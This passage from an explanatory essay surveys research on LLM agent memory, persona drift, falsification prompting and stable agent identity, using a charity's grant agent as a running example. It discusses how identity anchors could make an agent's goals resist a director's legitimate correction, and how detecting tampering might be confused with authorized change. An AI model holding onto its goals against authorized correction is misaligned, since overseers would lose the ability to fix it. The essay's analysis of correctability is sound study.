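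An agent that has to write its own notes can at least make them easier to check. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes requiring an agent to cite specific episodes for each conclusion it stores. *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes that an agent store several possible conclusions with a probability for each. Suppose a tool times out a few times because of a temporary fault. An agent that records only "this tool fails" will stop using it and never discover that it works again. If the agent also records that the fault may be temporary, it has a reason to try again.

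A fixed profile, which the agent rereads but cannot change, takes fewer resources than any of these. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that repeating the full profile reduced drift in models playing simulated people, without any system to monitor them. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that adding a single exchange to a long coding session brought back the model's usual manner, but cautions that the exchange made models more compliant in general and was not a specific cure for drift. The agent's memory can also override a fixed profile, as it did the restored description in Tallam's experiment.

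### Looking for evidence against a belief

Developers can also prompt an agent to look for signs that it is wrong. In a 1960 experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, Peter Wason asked people to work out a hidden rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 satisfied. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether these fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" learns little by proposing 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

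Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found that eleven models given a version of this task also tended to propose examples that fit their guess. Prompts to consider opposites, or to look for a second rule covering the examples that did not fit, raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. The improvement was mainly in models that reason before answering. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 40 percent when prompted to find two rules, but it wrote about twice as much text per turn. The larger Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, fell from 33 to 10 percent with the same prompt.

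*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's actions. Before the agent changes anything, it states what the action should achieve, lists ways the action could be wrong, and then checks for them. If a user asks it to split a dinner bill, for example, it might look for a message from a guest who canceled instead of confirming the guest list again. On difficult tasks in a set of simulated apps, the agent succeeded 85 percent of the time with reasoning and 82 percent without, compared with 70 and 56 percent for the best competing methods. The method adds a round of checks before every action that changes something.

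Both experiments concern claims that an observation can refute. The charity's agent could use the method on "I am a thorough reviewer" by looking for errors in its past reviews. An observation cannot refute a goal such as "I put small organizations first", so the agent would have to look instead for evidence that the goal no longer applies, such as a later instruction from the director. Oh and colleagues did not test this kind of search.

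### Whether agents should be stable on purpose

Most of these remedies make an agent easier to change, whereas Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, wants to make an agent's identity harder to lose. Menon argues that agents with a stable identity are more predictable and trustworthy, and therefore easier to align. Menon says "alignment becomes a moving target" if an agent's values can shift whenever its software summarizes a long conversation.

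Menon proposes spreading an agent's identity across six files, or anchors. They would hold its self-description, its memories, procedures it has learned, what it treats as important, its relationships, and a list of core values for checking whether it has changed. The model for this is Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could not form new memories but kept his skills and emotional responses. If one file is lost, the others should preserve most of the agent's character. In the proposal's formula, an agent that loses a file contributing a share *w* of its identity keeps at least

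1 − *w* − *d*,

where *d* is any damage this does to the other files. If the six files contribute equally and do not depend on one another, losing one leaves five sixths.

This is a good argument against drift. The charity cannot plan its grants, or explain them to donors, if its agent's priorities depend on when the last summary ran. But the proposal is untested. Only the files for the self-description and the memories exist, and Menon acknowledges that nobody has measured how independent the files would be.

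The same formula applies when the original goal is a mistake. A director who corrects one of six equal files has changed only a sixth of what supports the goal. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* points out more generally that methods for keeping a profile stable can preserve an inaccurate one just as well as an appropriate one. Menon suggests that a conflict between the files would reveal tampering, but a legitimate correction to one file would cause the same conflict. To tell tampering from correction, the agent would need to know who made the change and whether that person was authorized to make it.

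*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes a possible compromise. A company's agent has a core identity, which includes its role and required procedures. Only a formal process can change this core, but the agent's tone and self-presentation can change freely. The charity could put its funding goal in the core, where the director could replace it but neither the agent nor an applicant could. This would prevent the goal's official wording from drifting and give the director a recognized way to correct it. The agent's old notes would still need correcting after each change, and a director with the wrong goal in mind could use the same process to keep that goal in place.
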